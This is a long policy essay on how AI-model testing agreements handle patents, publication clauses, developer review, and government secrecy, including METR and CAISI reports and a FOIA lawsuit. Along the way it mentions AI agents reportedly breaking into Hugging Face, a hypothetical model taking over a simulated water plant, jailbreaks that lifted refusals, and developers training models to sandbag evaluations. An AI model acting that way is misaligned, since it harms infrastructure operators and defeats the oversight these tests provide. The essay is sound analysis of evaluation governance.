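Under the statutory default, if the contractor's staff were the only inventors, the contractor could own the patent and the developer would have its option. If the engineer was a joint inventor, the contractor and the developer would normally own the patent together, and each could use or license it without asking the other or sharing the proceeds. The developer could still take an exclusive licence to the laboratory's share. If the agreed field were AI model testing, the developer could then stop competitors from using the measurement on their own models, and private testing firms from using it at all. CAISI could still use it under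 the government's licence.

That assumes the patent is valid, but a court might well decide that comparing a prediction with a sensor reading is an abstract idea. The parties would then have copyright in the program, jointly if they wrote it together, and a set of predictions that both could use. A competitor that learned of the method could write its own program to do the same thing.

The consortium's terms would put the measurement in the public domain, so the laboratory and everyone else could use it on any model, no matter who thought of using a copy. The developer would give up an exclusive right that a court might not have upheld, and the contractor would give up royalties that were probably small. The laboratory could still keep the plant's layout secret. It should also withhold a variant of the question, perhaps about pressure instead of water level, in case a developer trains its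 model to predict tank levels badly.

The consortium's terms are better for this invention, but the parties need to choose them in advance. The statute requires the laboratory to offer the licensing option, and the Energy Department suggests recording in the agreement if the developer declines it. The developer will find it easier to decline before testing starts than after its engineer has invented something.

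## Writing the publication clause

Even if the laboratory owns every transcript from the water-plant test, it may be unable to publish any of them because they are full of the developer's confidential information. The agreement therefore needs a separate clause on publication. Developers generally want to read a report before it is published. Their rights after reading it can range from preparing a reply to blocking publication.

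### What the developer may do with a draft

The mildest clause only requires the laboratory to give notice. It sends the developer the finished report a few days before publication so the developer can prepare for questions from journalists and customers. This places little burden on the laboratory. The main risk is that the developer publishes its own, more favorable account first, so both sides should promise to wait for the agreed date.

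A right to comment also obliges the laboratory to consider corrections. This benefits the laboratory too, because the developer's engineers may know that a filter stayed on during runs labelled as unfiltered, and publishing a mistake of that kind would discredit the rest of the report. But reviewers who start by correcting errors tend to go on to object to the wording. The laboratory should therefore decide the final text, and the developer can have a page at the end to explain why it disagrees.

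Many developers will also ask for the power to remove confidential material. They have a strong case, since publishing a trade secret in a government report would end its secrecy. But the definition of confidential material determines how much they can remove. The water-plant agreement protects the model's outputs and visible reasoning even when nobody has marked them, so a developer with this power could remove the attack itself from the report. It might even claim that the success rate is confidential, because the laboratory calculates it from the outputs. The clause should therefore list what the developer can never remove: the model's name and version, the dates, the state of the safeguards, the number of runs and successes, and the laboratory's conclusions.

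A right to delay publication gives the developer time to make repairs. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI set for outside assessors in September 2026 include time to fix problems before findings are published. Similarly, computer security researchers who find a flaw normally tell the manufacturer first. If the laboratory has found a sentence that switches off the model's refusals, publishing it before the repair would mostly help attackers.

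If the developer releases the model while publication is delayed, its customers will be using a product with a flaw that the developer considers too dangerous to describe. The laboratory can limit the harm by reporting the flaw on time and withholding only how to exploit it. A delay also needs an end date, because one that lasts until the developer has fixed the flaw may never end.

Finally, the developer may want a veto over publication. It can argue, probably correctly, that it has no obligation to supply the model and that it will show more to evaluators whose report it can stop. Evaluators reply that a veto makes even the published reports less credible. Suppose laboratories carry out ten tests, four of which find a serious problem, and developers block two of those four. The public sees eight reports, two of them unfavourable, so serious problems seem to occur in 25% of tests when the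 real figure is 40%. A reader who knows about the veto but not how often developers use it cannot correct the figure, and may reasonably discount the six favourable reports.

### The consortium contract's publication terms

Articles 4.4 to 4.6 of NIST's consortium contract are a compromise. Both parties may use the research results, but NIST publishes them first, after members have had 30 days to check them for their proprietary information. Because the review is only for that purpose, it doesn't entitle a member to delay a result merely because it is embarrassing.

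NIST's right to publish first makes sense when a large group has worked on a shared method and nobody wants one company to announce it as its own. It would cause trouble in a test of a single model, because developers usually publish a system card, their report on a model's abilities, tests and risks, on release day. If the government had to publish first and could not do so until a 30-day review ended, the developer would have to leave the government's findings out of the card. A testing agreement should let both sides publish on release day.

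NIST also controls what members say about the consortium. Beyond the fixed statement in the amended contract, NIST tells members to send it drafts of any outside articles, such as newspaper opinion pieces, for clearance. They may repost consortium news on social media only if it came from NIST. A developer should not accept a similar rule in a testing agreement, because it may need to answer an unfavourable report quickly.

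For the water plant, the most important of these provisions excludes national-security tests of specific models, which need a separate agreement. Testing whether an unreleased model can take over a treatment plant is almost certainly a national-security test, so the laboratory could not rely on the right to use the results or on the 30-day limit, even if it and the developer both belonged to the consortium.

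The exclusion probably matters more for infrastructure than for any other subject. Research on attacks against water or power systems falls outside the general terms almost by definition, whereas a study of how to measure bias or factual errors can stay under them. Findings about such attacks are useful to thousands of utilities, but their details are unusually dangerous to publish, so the parties have good reasons to disagree about publication and no standard terms to settle it. CAISI has not published the separate agreements that would show how others have resolved this.

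A test can also produce findings outside its original purpose. Suppose evaluators set out to measure how well a model helps operators diagnose a faulty pump, and find that it readily explains how to silence the plant's alarms. A developer that disliked the finding could argue that the consortium's publication terms no longer applied. If there is any real chance of such a finding, the parties should sign the separate agreement before testing starts.

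### What governments have published, and who approved it

The American and British institutes published two joint reports in 2024, one on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on OpenAI's o1. They had tested both models before release, mainly on biology, hacking and software development. The Claude report appeared 28 days after the model's release, on November 19, and the o1 report appeared 13 days after that model's release, on December 18. When NIST announced the underlying memoranda in August 2024, it described the feedback the companies would receive but did not mention public reports. The institutes may therefore have had to negotiate each report separately. It is not publicly known whether the companies could have blocked publication.

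A year later, the companies themselves told the public about the government's findings. CAISI and UK AISI had found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and in September 2025 NIST referred readers to the companies' blog posts about the improvements they had made as a result. The posts are good evidence that the tests were useful, but weaker evidence of what the tests found, since a company is unlikely to write about a flaw it has not fixed. CAISI published its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 under its own name, but that model's developer had no agreement with CAISI and so no publication clause to invoke.

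UK AISI has published more in its own name, including findings that probably displeased the developers. It reported on the July 2026 incident one week after discovering it, and a detailed study of Claude Mythos 5's conduct followed. The first report came out so quickly that Anthropic either had no right to a 30-day review or did not insist on it. In December, after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, UK AISI also reported the model's success against the institute's hardest simulated network. The developers may still have had a veto and chosen not to use it because blocking a report could look worse than the report itself.

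Developers also summarise outside tests in their system cards, as OpenAI does for pre-deployment evaluations. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that testing with the American and British institutes informs its reviews of new models. A system card has the advantage of appearing when customers first get the model, but the developer chooses what goes into it.

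Suppose the model takes over the simulated water plant in 4 of 30 runs without safeguards and in none of 12 runs with them. The developer could write that a national laboratory found no successful attack on the version customers use. That would be accurate, but readers would not learn about the four successes, or that 12 runs are too few to rule out occasional success with the safeguards on. The agreement should give the laboratory the right to approve any sentence in the card that describes its work.

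### OpenAI's contracts with private evaluators

The review terms for private evaluators are better documented. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from the company's contracts with outside assessors. An assessor may publish research based on its work if the use is not commercial, the text reveals none of OpenAI's confidential information and OpenAI approves it in writing. OpenAI describes this review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the excerpt does not limit the grounds on which OpenAI can refuse approval, so on paper it has a veto.

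Its definition of confidential information is also broad. It includes the outputs of any model version that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. An assessor can avoid this restriction for the released version by waiting for the release. But evaluators often test an earlier checkpoint, or a version without safeguards, that OpenAI never releases. Under this wording, those results stay confidential after the launch. A separate excerpt ends most secrecy obligations after two years, except those covering trade secrets.

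The contract's terms are also confidential, so an assessor bound by this wording would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers that OpenAI had approved the report. OpenAI has evidently given METR, the non-profit evaluator, such permission, since METR has described the terms publicly.

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting report. Both sides informally understood that the staff would check for confidential information and not change the conclusions. According to METR, the review did not change the report's conclusions or tone. METR could also freely publish anything based only on information that had since become public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal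 oversight. METR had disclosed the same approval requirement in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Lucas Sato of METR has listed the material METR removed from its GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He added that the removals did not affect the conclusions. Readers cannot check this, but they know what kind of material is missing.

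METR later obtained better terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. None had a right to approve the report. As a courtesy, METR sent them a draft a week before planned publication, and it made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. The companies could still remove or anonymise their own non-public information.

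The companies could also leave the project silently at any point before they approved the use of that information. A company that expected a bad report could have used this right like a veto, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies influenced which removals it contested. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, so the pressure came from its need for access.

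A company that can narrow the scope of an investigation has less need to edit the report. In August 2026 METR published the results of a short investigation at OpenAI's offices into how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. The investigation concentrated on one week in July and did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had supplied data from only a limited period and whether it had refused any of the investigators' requests.

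| Text | Who published it | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | The American and British institutes | Not public |
| Security findings of CAISI and UK AISI, 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic, in blog posts that NIST recommended | Write the text itself |
| Reports on Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | UK AISI | Not public |
| Summaries in system cards | The developer | Write the text itself, subject to any unpublished promise to the evaluator |
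| Report on GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | METR | Approve or refuse the text |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, 2026 | METR | Remove its own non-public information, or leave silently |
| Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | METR | Remove information, with a public statement if the removal mattered |

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels each of its evaluation reports as a partnership or as having no company involvement. Twelve of the 15 are partnerships, and the other three concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Government laboratories could easily use the same label, but it would be more useful with a note on who approved the text.

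### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on the developer's employees, who must judge what they may tell it. In October 2026 OpenAI disagreed publicly over this with Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff whom it had dismissed. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

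Korbak reported that OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had told her that it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press or engaging in any foul play in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

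OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called the matter a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR. Neither side has published enough for an outsider to decide which account is right.

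OpenAI has continued to work with METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as organisations whose staff will assess its systems from inside the company. The protocols for these assessments cover publication, disclosure periods and how disputes are resolved. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed it but judged that it did not meet chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

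Whoever is right about the dismissals, a testing agreement can remove some of the engineers' uncertainty about what they may tell the laboratory. The water-plant agreement already names an engineer as the laboratory's contact. It should also list the subjects this person may discuss, and the developer should promise not to punish honest answers about them. The developer benefits too, because nobody can later claim that a disclosure outside the list was part of the job.

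### Why a 30-day review is too late

Suppose testing at the water plant ends on day 30, the developer releases the model to the public that day, and a 30-day review follows. The public will learn the result no earlier than day 60. By then, water utilities, other customers and attackers will have had the model for a month.

Even publication on day 60 requires the laboratory to finish its report on the last day of testing. If writing the report takes two more weeks, publication moves to day 74. If the plant operator also gets 30 days, starting only when the developer has finished, the report appears on day 104. The developer may have replaced the model by then, and can say, perhaps correctly, that the findings are out of date.

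(If only trusted partners get the model on day 30 and the public release comes months later, the developer has a good reason to object to a public report on day 60, because it would describe an unreleased product. The public deadline could then move to the release date, as long as the partners receive the findings along with the model.)

A fixed deadline limits the wait for the developer's reply, which is the slowest part of the process. If the developer has not objected in writing by the deadline, the laboratory may publish. But with a 30-day deadline, the report would still appear a month after the launch, so the review has to start earlier. The laboratory settles its methods by day 8, so it could send the developer the methods chapter the next day, to be cleared while the runs continue. Only the results and any log extracts would then need review at the end.

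METR's GPT-5 report suggests that a short review is feasible. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on August 1, 2025, and published its evaluation on August 7, the day OpenAI released the model. A national laboratory has more parties to satisfy, including the plant operator and the Energy Department. It could still aim for a full draft on day 37 and publication on day 44, with all parties reviewing the draft at the same time.

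Even with a deadline, the parties need a way to decide whether a disputed passage is a secret. If the developer decides, it can cut anything it dislikes, but it may share less information if the decision belongs to the laboratory. The parties could name a technical expert they both trust to rule within five days, while the laboratory publishes the undisputed passages.

### Statements of removal and release-day summaries

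A public notice that text has been removed requires little effort, and METR's reports show that developers will accept one. The notice is less useful if it covers only removals that the evaluator considers important. METR acknowledged that companies removed some interesting supporting detail from the *Frontier Risk Report* without triggering a notice. The laboratory could instead record the subject and approximate length of every removal and name the party that requested it. At the water plant, the developer, the operator and the government might each want something removed, and readers will draw different conclusions depending on which of them asked.

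A more basic limitation is that the statement can appear only in a published report. If the developer withdraws or the draft stalls in review, nobody outside learns that a test took place.

A short summary on release day solves most of this. The parties should agree its wording before the first run and leave blanks for the numbers, so that nobody is negotiating adjectives after seeing the result. For the water plant it might read:

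> The laboratory tested version [number] between [date] and [date]. Without safeguards, the model took control of a simulated water-treatment plant in 4 of 30 runs. With the safeguards that customers receive, it did so in 0 of 12. No human operators were defending the plant. The full report will appear by [date].

The summary does tell attackers, to some extent, that the model is worth trying, and the developer might object to that. But attackers can find this out themselves once the model is on sale, while a small utility has no practical way to run the test. The summary also contains no method and does not name the controllers. A more serious problem is that people will quote the numbers without the sentence about operators. The laboratory cannot prevent that, but it can refuse to let the developer quote only part of the summary in a system card.

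The laboratory should publish a summary even if the test was inconclusive or the developer ended it early. Otherwise readers will learn to treat a missing summary as bad news, which will hurt developers with nothing to hide.

### A clause for the water-plant test

The publication clause in the CRADA could contain these terms:

1. On the day of public release, the laboratory publishes the agreed summary. The developer may print it in its system card, but only in full.
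2. The laboratory sends the developer the methods chapter on day 9 and the full draft by day 37. The developer and the plant operator then have the same seven days to respond, and silence counts as consent.
3. Either may correct errors and remove information on the agreed list of secrets. Neither may remove the version, the dates, the state of the safeguards, the numbers of runs and successes, or the conclusions.
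4. The developer may have the laboratory hold back a method of attack for 30 days while it makes repairs, and may extend this once. The rest of the report appears on time.
5. The named expert decides disputes about secrecy within five days.
6. The report lists what each party removed and gives the general reason.
7. These terms continue to apply if the developer withdraws from the test.

A developer may well refuse some of these terms. The laboratory can compromise on the date of the full report, and perhaps on the length of the delay for repairs, but it should insist on the summary. It should also get its own agency to approve the clause before it signs, because officials above the laboratory may be able to forbid publication even when the developer has agreed to it.

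## When governments keep findings secret, and how outsiders can challenge it

The publication clause for the water-plant test limits what the developer can do to the report, but does not require anyone to publish it. Federal law also forbids some disclosures that both the laboratory and the developer would be willing to make.

### What can override a publication clause

The simplest way for a government to keep findings secret is to tell staff not to publish them. Senior officials decide what their agency publishes, and they can hold back a report without classifying it or citing a statute. A contractor-run laboratory is slightly more independent, but the Energy Department pays for most of its work and can tell the laboratory what it would prefer. A report withheld this way remains an ordinary government record, so outsiders can still request it.

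Classification is harder to get round, because someone who reveals classified information can lose their job or go to prison. Under a 2009 executive order, an official with the right authority may classify information that the government produces or controls if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The order's list of eligible subjects includes weaknesses in infrastructure, so a successful attack on a simulated water plant could easily qualify. The order forbids officials to classify something in order to hide a mistake or spare an organisation embarrassment, but outsiders can seldom prove that this happened without reading the document. (Information about the design of nuclear weapons is a special case. The Atomic Energy Act makes it secret from the moment it exists, even if a chatbot produced it.)

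The laboratory can reduce the risk by asking its classification officer for written guidance before the first run. The guidance might treat the model's version, the dates and the success rate as unclassified, and the commands that defeat a real controller as classified until the manufacturer has repaired it. An officer who decides this on day 29, after seeing an alarming result, will probably classify more. Results from any runs based on secret intelligence should go in a separate annex so that they do not delay the other findings.

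The Trade Secrets Act also makes officials cautious, because a federal employee who breaks it can face up to a year in prison and must be fired. An evaluator at CAISI who is unsure whether a success rate is the developer's trade secret may leave it out of the report. The developer's consent removes this problem, which is another reason for the agreement to list the facts that the developer cannot remove from the report. The list also records that the developer does not regard those facts as secret.

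The CRADA statute's five-year protection for new results could also keep a finding secret. The government may apply it to results that would have been confidential business information if they had come from the partner. The laboratory's director decides, or the parent agency does if a contractor runs the laboratory. Much of what evaluators learn about an unreleased model might meet this test, and five years is longer than most models stay on sale. The laboratory could reasonably agree to protect the logs and attack methods, but the CRADA should state that the facts in the release-day summary are not protected information.

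The CRADA can also make secrecy more visible. It could require any official who stops the report to do so in writing and give the legal ground, and let both parties announce that the government has withheld a finding. Because the Energy Department has to approve the CRADA, it would be agreeing to follow this procedure. Classification could still prevent the announcement, but an official who blocked the report merely because they disliked it would have to sign the decision.

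### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI's best-known reports before June 2026 were about Chinese models that anyone could download, so it needed no developer's permission to test them or to publish. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. The report also covered how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. In November 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, 2026, placed that model about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

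On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the June executive order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The instruction came as concern grew that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies. Officials were arguing about who should do the testing, and some thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

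The first objection from Congress came from one of the president's fellow Republicans, Senator Budd of North Carolina. In a letter of June 26, Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help later researchers, and that the DeepSeek reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also welcomed the NSA's involvement, wanted it to work with CAISI, and acknowledged the risk that foreign governments would steal American technology or tamper with it.

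CAISI continued to publish after the reported instruction. Its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8, a month after that instruction. It found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Later in July, while Moonshot was still preparing to release the weights of its next model, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). NIST's list of CAISI news also includes a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps people carry out a task, and an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

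The content of CAISI's reports may have changed, however. On August 13, Representative Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study both and publish its evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna also asked why officials had blocked CAISI's model assessments, though he cited the Kimi K3 assessment that CAISI had published the month before.

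An Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported on November 8 that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research". That claim is too broad, given what NIST had published since June. The pause probably applied mainly to American models, or officials may have relaxed it for Chinese ones. Neither the instruction nor any list of exceptions is public. If the pause covers only American models, CAISI is telling the public about the weaknesses of Chinese products but very little about those of the products most Americans use. An agency whose mandate includes promoting American companies should be particularly wary of that pattern.

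### The argument over secrecy

The administration has said little in public to defend the pause, but there is a serious case for it. If the American government reports that a new model is unusually good at breaking into networks, criminals learn which model is worth trying to manipulate, and foreign intelligence services learn which company's weights are worth stealing. A series of such reports would gradually reveal what the government can test for, and therefore what it might miss.

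Secret tests are also harder to cheat. A developer that knew the questions and the passing mark could train its model to score just below that mark and avoid the month of government testing that a covered model may face. And companies that volunteer may show evaluators more if they expect nothing to leak.

Officials in June could also argue that it was safer to err on the side of a pause, because they could still publish a delayed report later but could not take back a published one. Mythos had shown a level of hacking ability new to everyone, and the agencies had 60 days to build a process for dealing with it.

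These arguments strongly support keeping attack methods and test questions secret, but they give little support to withholding a report on a model whose weights are already public, since attackers can test the model themselves. They are also weaker for American models already on sale, because UK AISI publishes success rates for some of them. The argument for a temporary pause weakened in August, when the 60 days ended.

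Critics argue that a credible government estimate of what attackers can now do would help national security, because water utilities and hospitals could use it to decide how urgently to strengthen their defences. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) describes the pause as part of a broader weakening of the centre. It notes that in May the Commerce Department had removed a description of the new testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation.

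Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If a fault in CAISI's scaffold made a dangerous model look harmless, outside researchers might notice it in a published report, but the few officials who read a secret report probably would not.

### The unpublished framework

The administration also kept the rules of the new testing scheme secret. The June order classified the cyber benchmark but did not classify the voluntary framework that governs developers' dealings with the government. The framework was supposed to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and non-disclosure, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A testing agreement has to settle much the same subjects, so every developer negotiating with CAISI or a national laboratory would benefit from reading the framework.

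Officials briefed selected companies on the framework at staff-level meetings in early August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that companies that were not invited knew nothing of its contents. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes how a small laboratory could not find out whether its next model might be covered or which organisations would get early access to a competitor's model. Larger competitors could plan their launches around rules that the smaller firm had never seen.

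Groups from across the political spectrum opposed this secrecy. More than two dozen, including the free-market R Street Institute and the consumer organisation Public Citizen, signed a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories argued that the government has a "fundamental responsibility" to share how it reviews models before release, as Semafor (2026) reported.

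In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of August 3, five senators warned that customers who cannot predict when the U.S. government might restrict an American model may choose a Chinese one. They supported government action against dangerous models but wanted Congress to put the process into law. In the meantime, they asked for an unclassified explanation of the standards and legal powers, with a classified annex if necessary. Separating public from classified material in this way seems sensible, because a company can understand a procedure without knowing the test questions.

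### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that investigates and litigates over abuses of government power, sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the companies involved and the legal authority for it. It also asks for the companies involved in GOLD EAGLE, a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House announced in July, the terms on which they take part and the clearinghouse's legal authority.

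An agency ordinarily has 20 working days to answer a FOIA request and ten calendar days to decide whether to expedite it. None of the four agencies agreed to expedite. *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Florence, El-Mallawany et al., 2026) reports that Cairncross's office said it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". Protect Democracy sued on September 1, before the ordinary deadline had passed. Its proposed order, drafted for the judge to sign, would require a full search by September 15 and the release of the records by September 30 (Protect Democracy, 2026).

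Protect Democracy argued that a later victory would be much less useful, because developers were putting new models through the review every few weeks and each delay meant that officials applied the secret rules to another model. Its *Complaint* (2026) adds that independent evaluators could not tell whether the government's review tested for failures like the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The complaint also says that the group was not seeking the classified benchmark or threshold. It quotes an unnamed White House official who told Axios that the fact that the framework is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

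The first release, in mid-September, came from the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Marcus found little unredacted in its 132 pages except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. The two sides then agreed on producing documents, according to The Information, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories.

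On October 30 Cairncross's office replied for all four agencies and released nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the accompanying index, which lists each withheld document and the reason for withholding it. The list, called a Vaughn index after a 1973 case, covers 30 records totaling 60 pages.

| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
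|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming approved trusted partners, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index lists no terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE. The government cited the draft order for the legal authority behind both programmes, but it wrote that draft nine days before the president signed the final version. It may never have written a separate legal analysis of the finished framework, unless the search missed other records.

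### The four exemptions

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified. The government warns in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. The 2009 classification order uses "exceptionally grave damage" for top-secret information and "serious damage" for secret information, so the letter's wording doesn't show which level applies. The classification claim is surprising after the White House official's remark in August. Perhaps the official was mistaken, only part of the framework is classified, or someone classified it after Protect Democracy asked for it. The order allows classification after a request, but only one document at a time and under the direction of a senior official.

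Judges usually defer to the government on whether disclosure would harm national security, but they are more willing to check whether officials followed the classification rules. People generally need a security clearance to receive classified information, so a judge may ask how the companies' staff came to see the framework.

Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects technical information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with federal agencies. A company's description of a newly discovered flaw would clearly qualify. A set of rules the government wrote itself seems much less likely to qualify, unless it repeats technical details a company supplied. The list of trusted partners is not obviously information about a threat either.

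Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from outsiders. In Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019), the Supreme Court held that information can be confidential if its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. According to the index, officials derived the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. This is one of the government's better arguments, because companies commonly keep such lists private. Security is another reason for secrecy, because the messages would show foreign spies which organisations have access to the most powerful hacking models. But the case for secrecy would not cover a partner that had already announced its access, and it hardly justifies withholding all 46 pages.

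Exemption 5 protects certain communications within the government, including legal advice, frank discussion before a decision and the president's consultations with close advisers. The draft order fits this description well, but the framework fits less easily because it is a finished document that officials have shown to companies. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected a similar claim to withhold a presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had distributed widely within the government. That ruling does not bind other judges, but officials have shared the framework outside the government, which they had not done with the directive.

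The government often combines these grounds. In May the U.S. government (2026) relied on exemptions 1, 3 and 5 to defend withholding an entire memorandum in a separate case. Even when an exemption applies, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado has explained that an agency may withhold non-exempt passages only if they are "inextricably intertwined" with exempt ones. The letter of October 30 asserts that none of the 60 pages contains anything that can be separated. That is hard to believe of a seven-page framework, which presumably includes routine instructions about whom to contact and when.

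The government has to justify each exemption in court, and the judge may read the documents privately before deciding. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by November 6. Protect Democracy seems to have a good chance of getting at least part of the framework and a much smaller chance of getting the draft order. But a judgment could take many months, and an appeal would add more.

### Asking for the water-plant report

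Suppose the model takes over the simulated plant in 4 of 30 runs and an Energy Department official tells the laboratory not to publish. An engineer at another town's water utility hears about the test and files a FOIA request.

The engineer should send the FOIA request to the department, because FOIA covers the records of federal agencies. A contractor's files may fall outside it unless the agency has a copy or its contract makes them government property. The laboratory can help by sending the department a complete copy of the report as soon as it is finished. The engineer should ask separately for the one-page summary and for the instruction not to publish, since a short request is quicker to process and the instruction may show who made the decision.

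If the report is not classified, the developer's filter scores would still fall under exemption 4, and the CRADA statute's ban on disclosing them would probably count under exemption 3. The laboratory itself measured the 4 successes in 30 runs, so the government did not really "obtain" them from the developer, as exemption 4 requires. The strongest ground for withholding them would be the statute's five-year protection, so the CRADA should exclude the summary from that protection. Exemption 5 would protect the evaluators' drafts and their advice to the department, but usually not the plain facts in a finished report.

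The developer would then have a chance to object. A 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to consult a company before they release information that it considers confidential. If the agency still decides to release the information, the company can sue to prevent that under the Supreme Court's 1979 decision in Chrysler v. Brown. A developer that had agreed in advance to publish the summary would have few grounds to object. Without such an agreement, the lawsuit could easily continue until after the model had gone out of use.

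The engineer can also obtain only records that exist. If an official gives the laboratory an instruction by telephone and nobody writes it down, there is no record to request. The five senators saw the same danger in the government's informal demands on developers. The U.S. Senate letter asks how officials record the model changes they request, so that the records comply with FOIA and the Federal Records Act.

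### Congress, inspectors general and whistleblowers

Congress can get information that the public cannot. FOIA's exemptions do not allow agencies to withhold records from Congress, and its committees can hear classified evidence in closed session. An individual member has much less power than a committee. Budd, Khanna and the five senators could ask questions and set deadlines for the answers, but nobody had to reply. A committee can issue a subpoena, usually with the support of its majority. The administration may still refuse to comply, and the courts settle such disputes slowly.

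A committee that obtained the water-plant report could publish it, subject to its chamber's rules on classified material. The Constitution also protects members from prosecution or lawsuits for what they say in Congress, so a senator could read the success rate aloud during a debate. A more dependable solution would be a law requiring CAISI to publish a summary of every test by the day the model is released, with narrow exceptions that an official must justify in writing.

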